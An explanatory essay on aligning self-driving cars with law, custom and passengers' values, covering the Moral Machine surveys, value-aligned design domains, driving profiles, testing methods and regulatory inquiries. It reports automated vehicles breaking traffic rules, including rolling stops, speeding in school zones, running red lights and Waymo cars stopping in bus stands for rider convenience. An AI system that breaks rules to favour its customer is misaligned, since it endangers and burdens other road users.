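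On December 4, 2026, Tesla began releasing a fuller version of its assisted-driving system in China, which handles city streets but still needs a supervising driver, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026). In the first test drives, summarised in the Chinese technology report *迟到的FSD，还能搅动中国汽车市场吗？* (金, 2026), testers praised how the car found gaps and overtook in dense traffic. The car also entered cycle lanes, drove on solid lines and slowed down for no clear reason.

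Most of the reported faults involve rules and road markings. Testers most liked how the car changed lanes in heavy traffic, which depends much more on convention. The Chinese cars committed 14 violations each, though in a single session, which suggests that access to local data isn't enough to make a car drive lawfully. If local drivers often cross solid lines, the data may even teach the car to do the same.

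### Forty million decisions

The largest study of moral judgements about self-driving cars used the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the results, which cover about 40 million decisions from millions of people in 233 countries and territories.

Each session presented 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car could no longer stop. The visitor chose whether it should stay on course or swerve, knowing who would die either way. One dilemma was completely random. The other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: sex, age, fitness, social status, number of people, and humans against pets. The researchers also varied whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether sparing someone required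 the car to swerve.

Because the website combined these features at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. They measured the difference between the probability of sparing a character with a feature and that of sparing one without it. For age, the difference was 49 percentage points in favour of the young. Respondents choosing between young and old always spared one group, so the two probabilities add up to 100%, and they must have spared the young about 74.5% of the time.

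The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were much weaker. The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their answers were, which produced three clusters:

| Cluster | Countries | How the answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger preference for staying on course |
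| Eastern | Many East Asian and Islamic countries | Weaker preference for sparing the young over the old |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some places with French influence | Stronger preference for sparing women, the young, the fit and people of high status, but a weaker one for humans over pets |

The differences correlated with other facts about the countries. People in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving the larger group. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because they were used to seeing people break rules. In countries with more economic inequality, respondents favoured people of high status more strongly. Countries differ in many ways at once, so these correlations don't establish causes.

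### What the answers can support

The respondents chose to take part, and those who gave their details were mostly young, male and college-educated. The Moral Machine team replied that their clusters resembled cultural groupings that other researchers had already found, and that reweighting the American answers to match the population gave similar results. They still warned policymakers not to treat the data as definitive. These checks support the claim that countries differ more strongly than they support any one country's figures. People without internet access couldn't take part, and in many countries they may well be the ones who walk along the most dangerous roads.

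The website also forced people to choose, so a respondent who thought that age shouldn't matter could express this only by choosing without regard to age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, offered the option of treating people equally, and most respondents chose it for sex, age and status. This seriously weakens the case for using the survey to justify sparing the young, because people may prefer the young when they have to pick and still not want a car to pick on that basis.

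The dilemmas were also unrealistically certain, since respondents knew each character's age and who would die. The team acknowledged this and said that adding uncertainty would have made the study unmanageable. A real planner has to weigh small risks to people it can barely classify, and a 49-point preference doesn't establish how much extra risk to an old person would be acceptable to protect a young one.

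A later study by some of the same researchers, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (2020), used three versions of the trolley problem. People in every country ranked the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, but approval varied a good deal between countries. This supports the general picture of shared patterns that vary in strength by country. The study didn't retest preferences about age, sex or status.

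Even an accurate survey wouldn't show that a car should follow the majority. In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion*, Awad, Anderson and colleagues (2020) note that the public may be biased or poorly informed, and that a majority may impose its interests on a minority. They still want the public to have a role, because experts also struggle with these trade-offs. The German ethics commission, for example, wrote in explaining its rules that software can't always save the driver but can't put the driver last either. Awad and colleagues propose collecting people's answers to carefully designed dilemmas and using a program to extract a readable principle from them. Policymakers could then debate the principle before it was used in cars, though German law would already rule out a principle based on age.

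### A city where drivers don't yield

The main argument for matching local custom goes as follows:

1. Road users rely on custom to predict what others will do.
2. A car that departs from custom is harder to predict, so it causes collisions or delays.
3. A car should not cause collisions or delays that it could avoid.
4. Therefore, a car should follow local custom.

Suppose a city's law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians at crossings, but hardly any do, so pedestrians wait for a gap or run. If an automated car stops, the driver behind may be surprised and run into it. The result could be worse on a road with two lanes in each direction, where a pedestrian who trusts the stopped car may walk past it into the path of a driver in the next lane who can't see her. The first two premises therefore hold in this city.

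The third premise doesn't lead to the conclusion, because following custom is dangerous too. People who can't find a gap run between moving cars, and a car that never yields helps perpetuate this. The argument would work only if yielding caused more harm than not yielding, but the car can do a lot to make yielding safer. It can slow down early, so the driver behind has time to react, and stop well short of the crossing, so the pedestrian and the driver in the next lane can see each other. If the car behind is too close to stop, the autonomous car can keep going. Local custom should affect how the car yields, but it isn't a good reason never to yield.

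The benefit of yielding to a pedestrian depends on how many other cars yield. If a car reaches the crossing every five seconds and a share $p$ of them yield, a pedestrian who never finds a natural gap waits for about $1/p$ cars, or $5/p$ seconds. She waits more than eight minutes if 1% of cars yield, 50 seconds if 10% yield, and 10 seconds if half yield.

Pedestrians may also change their behaviour. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes simulated pedestrians that learned to cross in one kind of traffic and then trained further in slower, lighter traffic where vehicles yielded more often. After the further training, they hesitated less, abandoned fewer crossings, and walked more and ran less. Speed, traffic density and yielding all changed together, so yielding may not explain all of the change. But a developer who treats running across the road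 as a fixed local custom may be mistaking a response to bad driving for a preference.

### Conventions and harmful habits

One way to tell a convention from a harmful habit is to imagine every driver in the city changing the behavior overnight. If they all reversed the meaning of a headlight flash, nobody would be better or worse off once everyone had learned it, whereas if they all began to yield at crossings, fewer people would get hurt and drivers would lose a few seconds.

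| Local practice | If everyone changed | If only one car changed | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A headlight flash means "after you" | No lasting difference | Others would misread it | Follow the practice |
| Drivers going uphill go first on narrow streets | Little difference | Standoffs | Follow the practice |
| Drivers don't yield at crossings | Fewer injuries | Some risk, which careful braking can reduce | Yield, with care |
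| Drivers speed past schools | Fewer injuries | Some impatience behind | Keep to the limit |

The experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) made a similar distinction. One wanted cars to adapt to customary ways of yielding, while another said cars should follow the law at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore it.

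Following distance is harder to classify, because a short gap is both a convention and a danger. Suppose local drivers leave 15 m. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the braking assumptions that gave a 40 m gap at 72 km/h give about 14 m at 36 km/h. An autonomous car can therefore match the local gap in slow, dense traffic, where leaving more would invite others to keep cutting in. At 72 km/h it has to leave the full 40 m and accept that drivers will move into the space.

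A foreign company that overrides a local driving habit is not necessarily imposing its own values, because the way people drive is poor evidence of what they value. Someone who never yields in her car may be angry when nobody stops for her and her children. In the example, the city's own law also requires drivers to yield, so a car that stops is following a local decision. If the law gave cars priority instead, the injuries would be the company's only argument for overriding the habit. Its cars could still slow down near crossings, but it would have a weaker case for making them stop and hold up the traffic behind.

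## How the vehicle's purpose changes the target

Law and custom apply to everyone on a street, but vehicles are there for different reasons. Suppose an elderly man is slowly crossing a shopping street. No vehicle may endanger him, but what else a vehicle should do depends on whom or what it is carrying.

| Vehicle | Who it serves | What is urgent | What it may sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | Its owner and passengers | Usually little, sometimes an appointment | Time, energy, some comfort |
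| Robotaxi | The passenger, and the company that runs the fleet | The pick-up and the passenger's arrival | Time, fares, a convenient place to stop |
| Ambulance | The patient | Reaching the patient or the hospital | Other people's time, and some traffic rules if the way is clear |
| Heavy truck | The sender and the recipient of the goods | A delivery slot | Speed and its place in the traffic |
| Pavement delivery robot | A customer waiting for a parcel | Very little | Time, the parcel and the robot itself |

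A vehicle's priorities depend on the trip as much as on the type of vehicle. Sartor and Wyner's standing exception for emergency vehicles would allow an ambulance to drive around the waiting cars once the man is clear. But a patient with a spinal injury may need a smooth ride more than an early arrival, and after the crew has delivered the patient, the ambulance has no special reason to hurry.

A truck needs a longer following distance than a car. If it can rely on braking at only 3 m/s², instead of the 4 m/s² assumed for the car, the distance needed at 72 km/h rises from 40 m to about 59 m under otherwise identical assumptions. A pavement robot is light and carries nobody, so it can usually just stop. On a narrow pavement, though, a stopped robot can force a wheelchair user into the road.

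Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, describe one truck overtaking another on a motorway. The slower truck may slow down further to help the traffic behind, although no rule requires it and its own goal is to deliver on time. If the trucks are travelling at 90 and 88 km/h and the faster one has to gain 60 m, overtaking takes 108 seconds. If the slower truck drops to 83 km/h, overtaking takes 31 seconds. The slower truck loses less than two seconds, but it would never slow down if it put its delivery time strictly first.

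### An order of values for each trip

An ordinary operational design domain limits where and when a car may drive itself. The value-aligned version that Rakow and colleagues propose adds two things:

- An order of goals, which tells the car what it may sacrifice without asking. As in a rulebook, the order can leave some goals unranked.
- Conditions for entering, staying in and leaving the domain, with a level of confidence for each. The exit conditions also specify who takes over the choice, such as the driver or a remote operator.

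In the motorway example, the car may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow freely, because none of the three has priority. It can enter this domain only if it doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver has accepted a trip up to 20% longer. If the car is 85% confident that the trip will exceed that limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

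In an article for AIhub, the researchers apply the idea to punctuality and saving energy. Punctuality may matter more on the way to an important meeting, while saving energy may matter more on a leisure trip or a delivery. Where neither has priority, the car can decide or ask the passenger or a fleet manager.

Ranking punctuality first does not settle how fast the car should drive, because punctuality can be defined in different ways. A hypothetical 60 km motorway trip takes 30 minutes at 120 km/h and 36 minutes at 100 km/h. The slower trip uses about 31% less energy to overcome air resistance, which grows with the square of the speed. If the passenger's meeting starts in 35 minutes, the car has to average at least 103 km/h. If every minute saved counts, the car drives at 120. If only lateness counts, all speeds from 103 upwards are equally punctual, so the lower-ranked goal of saving energy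 brings the car down to 103.

On a leisure trip, with energy ranked first, the car would keep slowing down, because driving more slowly saves energy until the speed is quite low. A 20% tolerance keeps it from slowing below 100 km/h. Like Wongpiromsarn's risk thresholds, the tolerance keeps one goal from overriding all the others. If roadworks then make the trip longer than 36 minutes, the car has to ask someone.

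How a robotaxi should balance electricity use against delay may well depend on whether a fleet manager or a passenger is asked, because the company pays for the electricity and the passenger bears the delay. Neither of them represents the drivers behind the car.

Handing over a choice also takes time. Rakow and colleagues want the car to estimate the last moment at which an answer would still help, explain the conflict to whoever must decide, and prepare a fallback in case no answer comes. This suits choices about routes and cruising speeds, but there isn't time for it when a child runs into the road.

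The proposal has not yet been implemented, and it doesn't settle how often a car may rank a value below another and still count as upholding it. One suggestion is to look for a pattern, such as prioritizing the environment over efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A car could meet that target by saving energy only on stretches where doing so adds no travel time.

### Passengers against everyone else

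Ranking punctuality against energy use mostly affects the person in the car, but that person's safety can conflict with other people's. In 2015, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked 1,928 US residents about this conflict in six online surveys, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016).

In the first survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

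The next two surveys asked what people would want for themselves. Participants who imagined riding with a family member still tended to think the sacrifice was moral. But on a scale of 1 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice its passengers was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them at any cost. In the fourth survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in their own.

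Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each buyer is tempted to choose the protective car while hoping that others choose the one that minimises deaths. A law could remove the temptation by requiring the same software in every car. In the last two surveys, however, average support for such a law was below the midpoint of the scale, and the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without regulation to 21 with it. The researchers conclude that the law could cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the adoption of cars that are safer in every other way.

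The argument is strong if unavoidable crashes are rare. Suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, automated cars would kill 100, and a law requiring cars to minimise deaths would lower that to 98. If the law delayed the switch by a year, it would take 450 years to make up for the 900 extra deaths. But if such crashes are that rare, buyers have little reason to fear the law, because it would hardly ever require a car to sacrifice its passenger and would give the same buyers a little protection when they were on foot. They may therefore be reluctant more because the example is vivid than because of the risk.

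The surveys measured what people said about a product none of them could buy, and the participants, who were paid 25 cents each, were not a representative sample. Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that attitudes might change as the public got used to the subject. The Moral Machine later collected far more answers and found only a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, but its dilemmas didn't cover what people would buy.

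Most conflicts between passengers and others involve small risks or discomfort. Tolksdorf and colleagues' collective planner, for example, lowered the risk to others by slightly raising the risk to its own car. A law or a company could mandate that tradeoff without requiring anyone to ride in a car that might sacrifice them.

A car can also harm people without its makers noticing. Rakow and colleagues describe a car that overtakes cyclists closely and can't detect that this frightens them. Developers could forbid close overtaking, rank the cyclists' comfort above travel time, or teach the car to recognise signs of discomfort. They would first have to hear from the cyclists, who might also mention noise and splashing water. A company that collects ratings only from passengers won't hear about either.

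Purpose also affects the conflict between protecting passengers and protecting people outside the car. A company that sells private cars has to please the buyer, while a robotaxi company also has to keep its permits, which gives it a reason to care about people outside the car. A robotaxi driving empty to its next pick-up has no passenger to protect, so it can brake as hard as the traffic behind allows, or hit a wall to avoid a pedestrian.

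### Letting the user set the style

Private owners already choose some of their car's priorities. In 2021, InsideEVs described three Tesla driving profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive, and said that Average and Assertive allowed illegal rolling stops. Tesla now has five profiles, each of which controls both speed and lane changes. According to Tesla, Standard drives at normal speed and adjusts to the flow of traffic, while Chill keeps to slower lanes and makes few lane changes.

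Owners used to be able to set a maximum speed as well. According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, the profiles replaced that control, and more assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that in August 2026 Elluswamy indicated Tesla had no plans to restore the setting, which he called an "anti pattern". Tesla instead wants the car to learn what its occupants like, though the owner still pays any speeding fine. Some owners complained that Standard was too fast, and others that even Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. Owners also complained that a profile could change from one update to the next.

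The choices also vary by country. In June 2026, The Driven listed four profiles in Australia, and Mad Max was not among them. Another version of Tesla's manual includes a percentage speed offset.

Researchers are trying to replace such presets with a style fitted to each person. For *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 30 people filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving history, then drove 20 scenarios each in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. One network turned each questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another did the same for recordings of the person's driving. Training made the two lists similar only when they came from the same driver. The driving model takes the questionnaire's list as an extra input, and reinforcement learning rewards it for acting as that driver would.

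A passenger can also give an instruction such as "I'm in a rush". To train the model to respond, Wang and colleagues had a language model suggest how much safety, efficiency and comfort should count for each instruction, along with a preferred speed and a minimum time to collision. Experts then reviewed the numbers.

Ten evaluators compared the model's driving with recordings of the real drivers and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. For the four drivers reported, the average ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an earlier method. Two of the four had contributed no driving data to this stage of the training, so a questionnaire can apparently reveal a fair amount about how someone drives. But similarity to a person's own driving doesn't show how they want to be driven, since someone who drives impatiently may still want a calm ride.

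Aggressive instructions made the car faster but less safe. Its average speed was 7.7 m/s under aggressive instructions and 6.2 m/s under conservative ones, while its success rate on the test routes fell from 71.6% to 67.4%. In emergency-braking tests, the aggressive instruction lowered one driver's score, which combines progress with penalties for violations, from 95 to 84. The aggressive style permits a shorter time to collision, so the passenger saves time partly by reducing other people's safety margin.

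Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Like Yourself*, try to limit such effects by retraining only the last part of the network, which outputs the trajectory. They recorded 55 hours of simulator driving by 50 people, who drove the same one-kilometre routes repeatedly. The repetition helps to separate a person's habits from chance. Leaving the rest of the network unchanged preserves what it has learned about recognising the scene, but doesn't by itself protect the cyclist, because the retrained part determines how close the vehicle passes.

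One way to decide which values a passenger may set is to ask who bears the consequences. She can choose the scenic route, gentler acceleration or a later arrival, since she is the one who waits. Following the car in front more closely or speeding past a school endangers other people as well as her, and they haven't consented to that risk just because she selected an aggressive driving mode such as Mad Max. Many settings fall in between. A very slow car delays the drivers behind it, and frequent lane changes save the passenger time but make others brake.

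Supporters of more choice can point out that people already choose how they drive and are held responsible for it, and that a Tesla driver remains legally responsible. This is a good argument for letting her make the car more careful, and it would support bringing back a maximum speed setting, at least for keeping the car at or below the limit. It gives less support to a setting above the limit, because a fine paid afterwards doesn't protect the person she might hit. Speed matters most where people are walking. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, Sinkewicz (2026) reports that a Belgian road-safety group found the system speeding in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested around Brussels.

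A robotaxi passenger isn't driving, so the company can't shift responsibility for the vehicle's speed to them. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition about alleged speeding by Tesla's robotaxis in active school zones (NHTSA, 2026). The petition includes three links to videos as evidence. If the allegation is true, Tesla alone chose those speeds.

### 8,309 parking tickets

A private driver who stops in a bus stand weighs her own convenience against her own fine. When a robotaxi does it, the passenger gets the convenience, the company pays the fine and the people on the bus lose time. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) cites city data showing that Waymo's cars received 8,309 tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines of $957,008. In 2024 they received 589.

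The weekly number rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026. Growth in Waymo's Bay Area fleet, from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, probably explains much of the increase. But there is no sign in the figures that the cars are getting better at finding legal places to stop.

According to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026), 2,038 of Waymo's San Francisco tickets, the largest group, were for stopping in stands reserved for buses and other specific vehicles. Others were for double parking and for blocking traffic or bike lanes. One address near Fisherman's Wharf accounted for 577 tickets, and the three locations with the most tickets accounted for about 15% of the total. In Austin, 64 of Waymo's 83 parking citations were for tow-away zones, according to Popa's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in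 Austin* (2026).

Waymo responded to the San Francisco figures by saying that it pays its tickets "like any other driver", works with the city and keeps improving. In a fuller explanation of the 2024 tickets, a spokesman had told reporters that the cars take the "safest action available" while picking up or dropping off riders, NewsNation reported. Waymo also said that a car may use a commercial loading zone if the only alternatives are a congested main road or a place much further from the rider's destination, according to Carscoops.

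Avoiding a congested main road can be a safety reason for stopping in a loading zone. Stopping there to be closer to the destination is usually a service to the customer. It puts the passenger's convenience above a law that reserves the zone for others, much as Tesla put a smooth trip above a stop sign when it let its cars make rolling stops.

Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, defends the cars, arguing that they stop to let people in and out, not to park, and that San Francisco has far too few legal places to do so. He would give shared vehicles more of the space that private cars now occupy. Kucera (2026), in *San Francisco Should Not Give Free Curb Space to Waymo*, objects to letting one of the world's most valuable companies use public space for free. Both are arguing about how the city should allocate kerb space. Until the city changes that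 allocation, a robotaxi in a bus stand is taking space that the city has given to bus passengers.

The harm from a single stop is usually small. If a bus carrying 40 people waits 30 seconds for a robotaxi to move, the passengers lose 20 minutes in total, perhaps to save one rider a two-minute walk. According to city figures cited by The Washington Times (2025), public transport lost more than two hours of service in 2024 because Waymo's cars parked illegally and collided with transit vehicles. That is little for a whole year, but the weekly number of tickets has since risen about thirteenfold.

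The fines are unlikely to change this. They average about $115, and if San Francisco accounted for 100,000 of Waymo's weekly rides, they would add up to about 17 cents a ride. Koopman made much the same point in Electrek, saying that the cost of a ticket "is nothing to Waymo".

A more direct remedy is to change where the cars may stop. Waymo could move its pick-up point away from an address that has produced 577 tickets and ask riders to walk a little further. Some riders can't, so the acceptable distance should depend on the passenger. A value-aligned operational design domain could set a shorter limit for someone who uses a wheelchair. The city can also restrict stops itself. For Fleet Week in October 2026, it banned Waymo pick-ups and drop-offs north of Francisco Street near the Wharf and in part of the Marina, according to *Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026). KQED's *Thinking of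 Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* reports that officials based the restrictions on "lessons learned" from a traffic jam on July 4.

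## Testing whether a vehicle is aligned

San Francisco's parking records show where Waymo's cars stop illegally, but they show little about how the cars trade off a cyclist's safety against a minute's delay. A tester can learn more by questioning the driving system, running it through simulated scenes, counting its crashes, or investigating its traffic violations on the road.

### A driving test with six questions

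Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, tried to design a short "driver's test" that would tell aligned systems from misaligned ones. They describe a person's values with a reward function $R$. A policy $\pi'$ counts as aligned to within a tolerance $\epsilon$ if, from every situation $s$, its expected return is at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible:

$$V_R^*(s) - V_R^{\pi'}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } s$$

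A car that drives well on average but badly near schools does not meet this condition, because it covers every situation.

Nobody can drive a car through every situation, so the tester asks the system which of two trajectories it prefers. For example, a reward function might deduct points only for delay and for passing a cyclist with less than 1.5 m of clearance. The system's priorities then depend on one number, $k$, the seconds of delay that count as much as one metre of missing clearance. If the system would rather wait 10 seconds than pass half a metre too close, $k$ is above 20. If it would rather pass 10 cm too close than wait a minute, $k$ is below 600. The tester doesn't need to ask whether it would wait five seconds to avoid passing half a metre too close, because any system with $k$ above 20 would. Dropping such redundant questions keeps the test short. Brown and colleagues needed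 only two questions in a simple grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without entering water.

A system can give the right answers and still disagree with the tester. A tester whose $k$ is 100 would wait 25 seconds to avoid passing half a metre too close. A system with a $k$ of 30 would not wait that long, even though it answers both questions correctly. To detect the difference, the tester has to add questions closer to the point where her own preference changes.

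Brown and colleagues also tried the method in a driving simulator, where a program with a known reward function simulated the human's preferences between pairs of trajectories. From 100 of these preferences, they built a six-question test that classified every candidate correctly, but the candidates were other sets of reward weights, not trained driving networks. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%.

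The method assumes that the system always picks whatever maximises some reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features that the human's values also depend on. Neither assumption reliably holds for current end-to-end models. A network trained by imitation may give cyclists 1.5 m of space in daylight and 0.9 m at dusk because the drivers in its recordings did, so no single $k$ describes it. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be very complex and that a neural network can learn them. But if a network has no feature for a school bus's stop arm, no choice of weights can express the arm's importance.

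A developer can still test a network on such questions by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two trajectories. It is useful to know, for example, that the network gives a rolling stop a higher probability than a full stop in a particular scene. But if no stable reward function underlies these probabilities, six correct results don't guarantee that the seventh will be correct.

Outsiders usually can't query a network's preferences directly and can only observe its behavior. Brown and colleagues say this makes exact verification impossible, because a policy that acts correctly once may act differently the next time it faces the same situation.

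### Simulated scenes and ranked rules

Testers learn more from watching a car if they choose the scenes and have a way to judge the result. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) combines simulated scenes with a rulebook of 19 rules covering collisions, distances to other road users, lane position, speed, progress and comfort. The researchers sort the rules into seven groups and rank the groups, since 19 rules have more than $10^{35}$ possible orders. A tester can change the ranking to suit the vehicle, for example by putting progress above road rules for an ambulance on duty.

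Each rule has a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it. In an example with four rules, avoiding collisions has a weight of 8, the next rule has a weight of 4, and the bottom two, which are not ranked against each other, have a weight of 1 each. A car that collides and passes too close on the right scores 9. A collision counts for more than breaking all three lower rules, whose weights add up to 6. The total depends on which rules the car broke but not how badly, so a scrape counts the same as a high-speed crash. Separate violation scores measure severity.

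The scenes are short programs that specify ranges for values such as speed and braking, so one program can generate many versions of a scene. Chang and colleagues chose 200 programs to represent the variety of ordinary traffic. They based another 27 on near-accidents and crashes in California collision reports, and a language model wrote the first drafts of these. For each program, a search algorithm tried 30 versions, using earlier results to look for serious violations.

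The tests covered two driving agents, a rule-based planner that followed a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The average score runs from 0 (no rules broken) to 1 (all rules broken).

| Scenes | Planner: runs with a broken rule | Planner: average score | Learned policy: runs with a broken rule | Learned policy: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 76.6% | 0.127 | 96.9% | 0.134 |
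| Ordinary, with a pedestrian | 86.4% | 0.124 | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 0.470 | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with people on foot or on bicycles | 98.0% | 0.265 | 92.7% | 0.105 |

The planner did better in ordinary traffic and the learned policy did better in near-accidents, perhaps because a planner that follows a given path is bad at getting out of the way. The algorithm searched for failures, and even a breach of a minor rule counted, so the percentages are not failure rates for normal driving. Both agents were much simpler than a commercial system. The results show that the benchmark can find faults, but not how well today's cars would do on it.

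The ranking helps distinguish failures that a pass-or-fail test would treat alike. In one scene, an oncoming vehicle turned left across the agent's path. In one run, the agent hit the vehicle after failing to yield. In another, it swerved and avoided a collision, but left the drivable area and crossed to the wrong side of the road. The collision ranks as worse.

To test whether people would agree with such verdicts, Chang and colleagues used an existing set of human judgements about pairs of trajectories in 92 scenes. Their ranking agreed with the combined human preference on about 81% of pairs, nearly as often as individual people do (about 84%). One disagreement involved pedestrians who walked up close to the car. The ranking, whose rules take no account of who caused a violation, favoured swerving to restore the distance. Most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians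 had closed the gap themselves.

None of the 19 rules covers traffic lights, stop signs or right of way, so a car could run a red light at an empty junction and still get a perfect score. Testers can add a rule for this, but a scenario test can only detect kinds of misbehaviour that someone has defined.

### What fewer injuries can show

Real roads produce situations that no tester thought of, and crash records show some of the results. Waymo's figure of 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries compares its cars' crash rate per mile with an estimate for human drivers. The uncertainty in such a figure depends mostly on the number of crashes, not the number of miles. If a fleet has two such crashes in 100 million miles, where human drivers would have had 20, the reduction is 90%. But the count could easily have been higher or lower by chance, and a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs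 from about 64% to 99%. The fleet is very probably safer than human drivers, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Deaths are even rarer. Human drivers in the US have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would average two in 200 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous would still have a 14% chance of driving that far without a fatal crash. Doing so would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers.

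The estimate for human drivers can also be disputed. It should cover the same kinds of streets at the same times of day, since a robotaxi that avoids motorways meets different dangers from the average driver. People also leave unreported many minor crashes that a robotaxi company would have to report. Serious injuries are a better basis for comparison because they are less likely to go unrecorded.

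A comparison for Tesla's supervised system is harder to interpret because the driver prevents some of the crashes that the software would cause, so a low crash rate reflects both the driver and the software. Citing a Reuters investigation, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) said in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have promoted the system with "misleading and incomplete safety statistics". Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in federal records limit what the public can learn about such crashes.

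A crash count also leaves out the cause. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which a Tesla with its driver assistance on killed an 82-year-old man. That death counts the same as one in which another driver hit a Tesla that was obeying the law.

Illegal driving may not cause any injuries for a long time. Waymo's school-bus recall involved 12 citations and no collisions. If each illegal pass had a one-in-100,000 chance of injuring a child, a fleet could make 1,000 passes with a 99% chance of injuring nobody. The allegation that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones also involves no crashes. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents and an estimated 1,000 vehicles, but *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the number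 of cars in service may be much smaller. Four incidents would be more worrying among a few dozen cars than among 1,000, but interpreting either figure also requires knowing how many school zones the cars drove through. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027 to decide whether to investigate.

Total injuries can also hide unfairness. Suppose human drivers would have injured 80 people in cars and 20 cyclists over a certain distance, while an automated fleet injures 10 people in cars and 25 cyclists. Injuries fall by 65% overall, but cyclists are worse off. Separate figures for each group would show this, though they are less certain because they rest on fewer crashes. They would still omit cyclists whom a car frightened but didn't hit.

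### Cars that stopped at a red light, then went

Records of traffic violations can reveal problems before anyone gets hurt. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened a preliminary evaluation of 2,882,566 Teslas on October 7, 2025. The evaluation covered 58 reports involving cars that ran red lights, changed into opposing lanes, tried to enter roads in the wrong direction or went straight from turn-only lanes. By December 3 the number had risen to 80, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

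These numbers don't give a violation rate either. Many drivers presumably never complain, and others brake before the car breaks the law. NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its cars had driven with the system on, which would at least supply a denominator. It also asked for complaints and other records of violations. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla replied in January that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand. Tesla expected to check about 300 a day, and then to analyse ten confirmed incidents a week.

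NHTSA granted a further extension on March 20, 2026, and has apparently not yet published a finding on why the cars broke the law. A preliminary evaluation is the first step towards a possible recall. NHTSA has upgraded a separate inquiry, into how the system performs in poor visibility, to an engineering analysis, which is a later step. Electrek reports that this inquiry covers nine incidents, including one death.

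In six of the crashes in the traffic-violation inquiry, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of these cars had apparently come to a complete stop first. A car that stops and then goes while the light is still red may have stopped for the car in front, or identified the light correctly at first and then mistaken another lane's green arrow for its own signal, so the stop doesn't prove that the car detected the red light and ignored it.

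The network may also have learned to treat a red light like a stop sign, even if it detected the colour correctly. Drivers in the recordings stop at both and later go, though at a stop sign they only wait until the way is clear. In many places they may also turn right on red after stopping, so a network could confuse the two patterns.

One way to separate these explanations is to replay the recorded scene with one thing changed:

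| Possible cause | What to change | What the car does if this was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| It read another lane's green arrow as its own light | Turn the arrow red | Stays at the line |
| It copied a car beside it that moved off | Remove that car | Stays at the line |
| Its map linked the lane to the wrong light | Correct the map | Stays at the line |
| It treats a red light like a stop sign | Add cross traffic | Waits for a gap, then goes on red |

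The results may still be ambiguous. For example, the car may go only when a green arrow and a moving vehicle beside it appear together, so removing either one keeps it at the line. An edited scene may also affect the network in ways the tester didn't intend. Outsiders can't run the test without Tesla's software and recordings.

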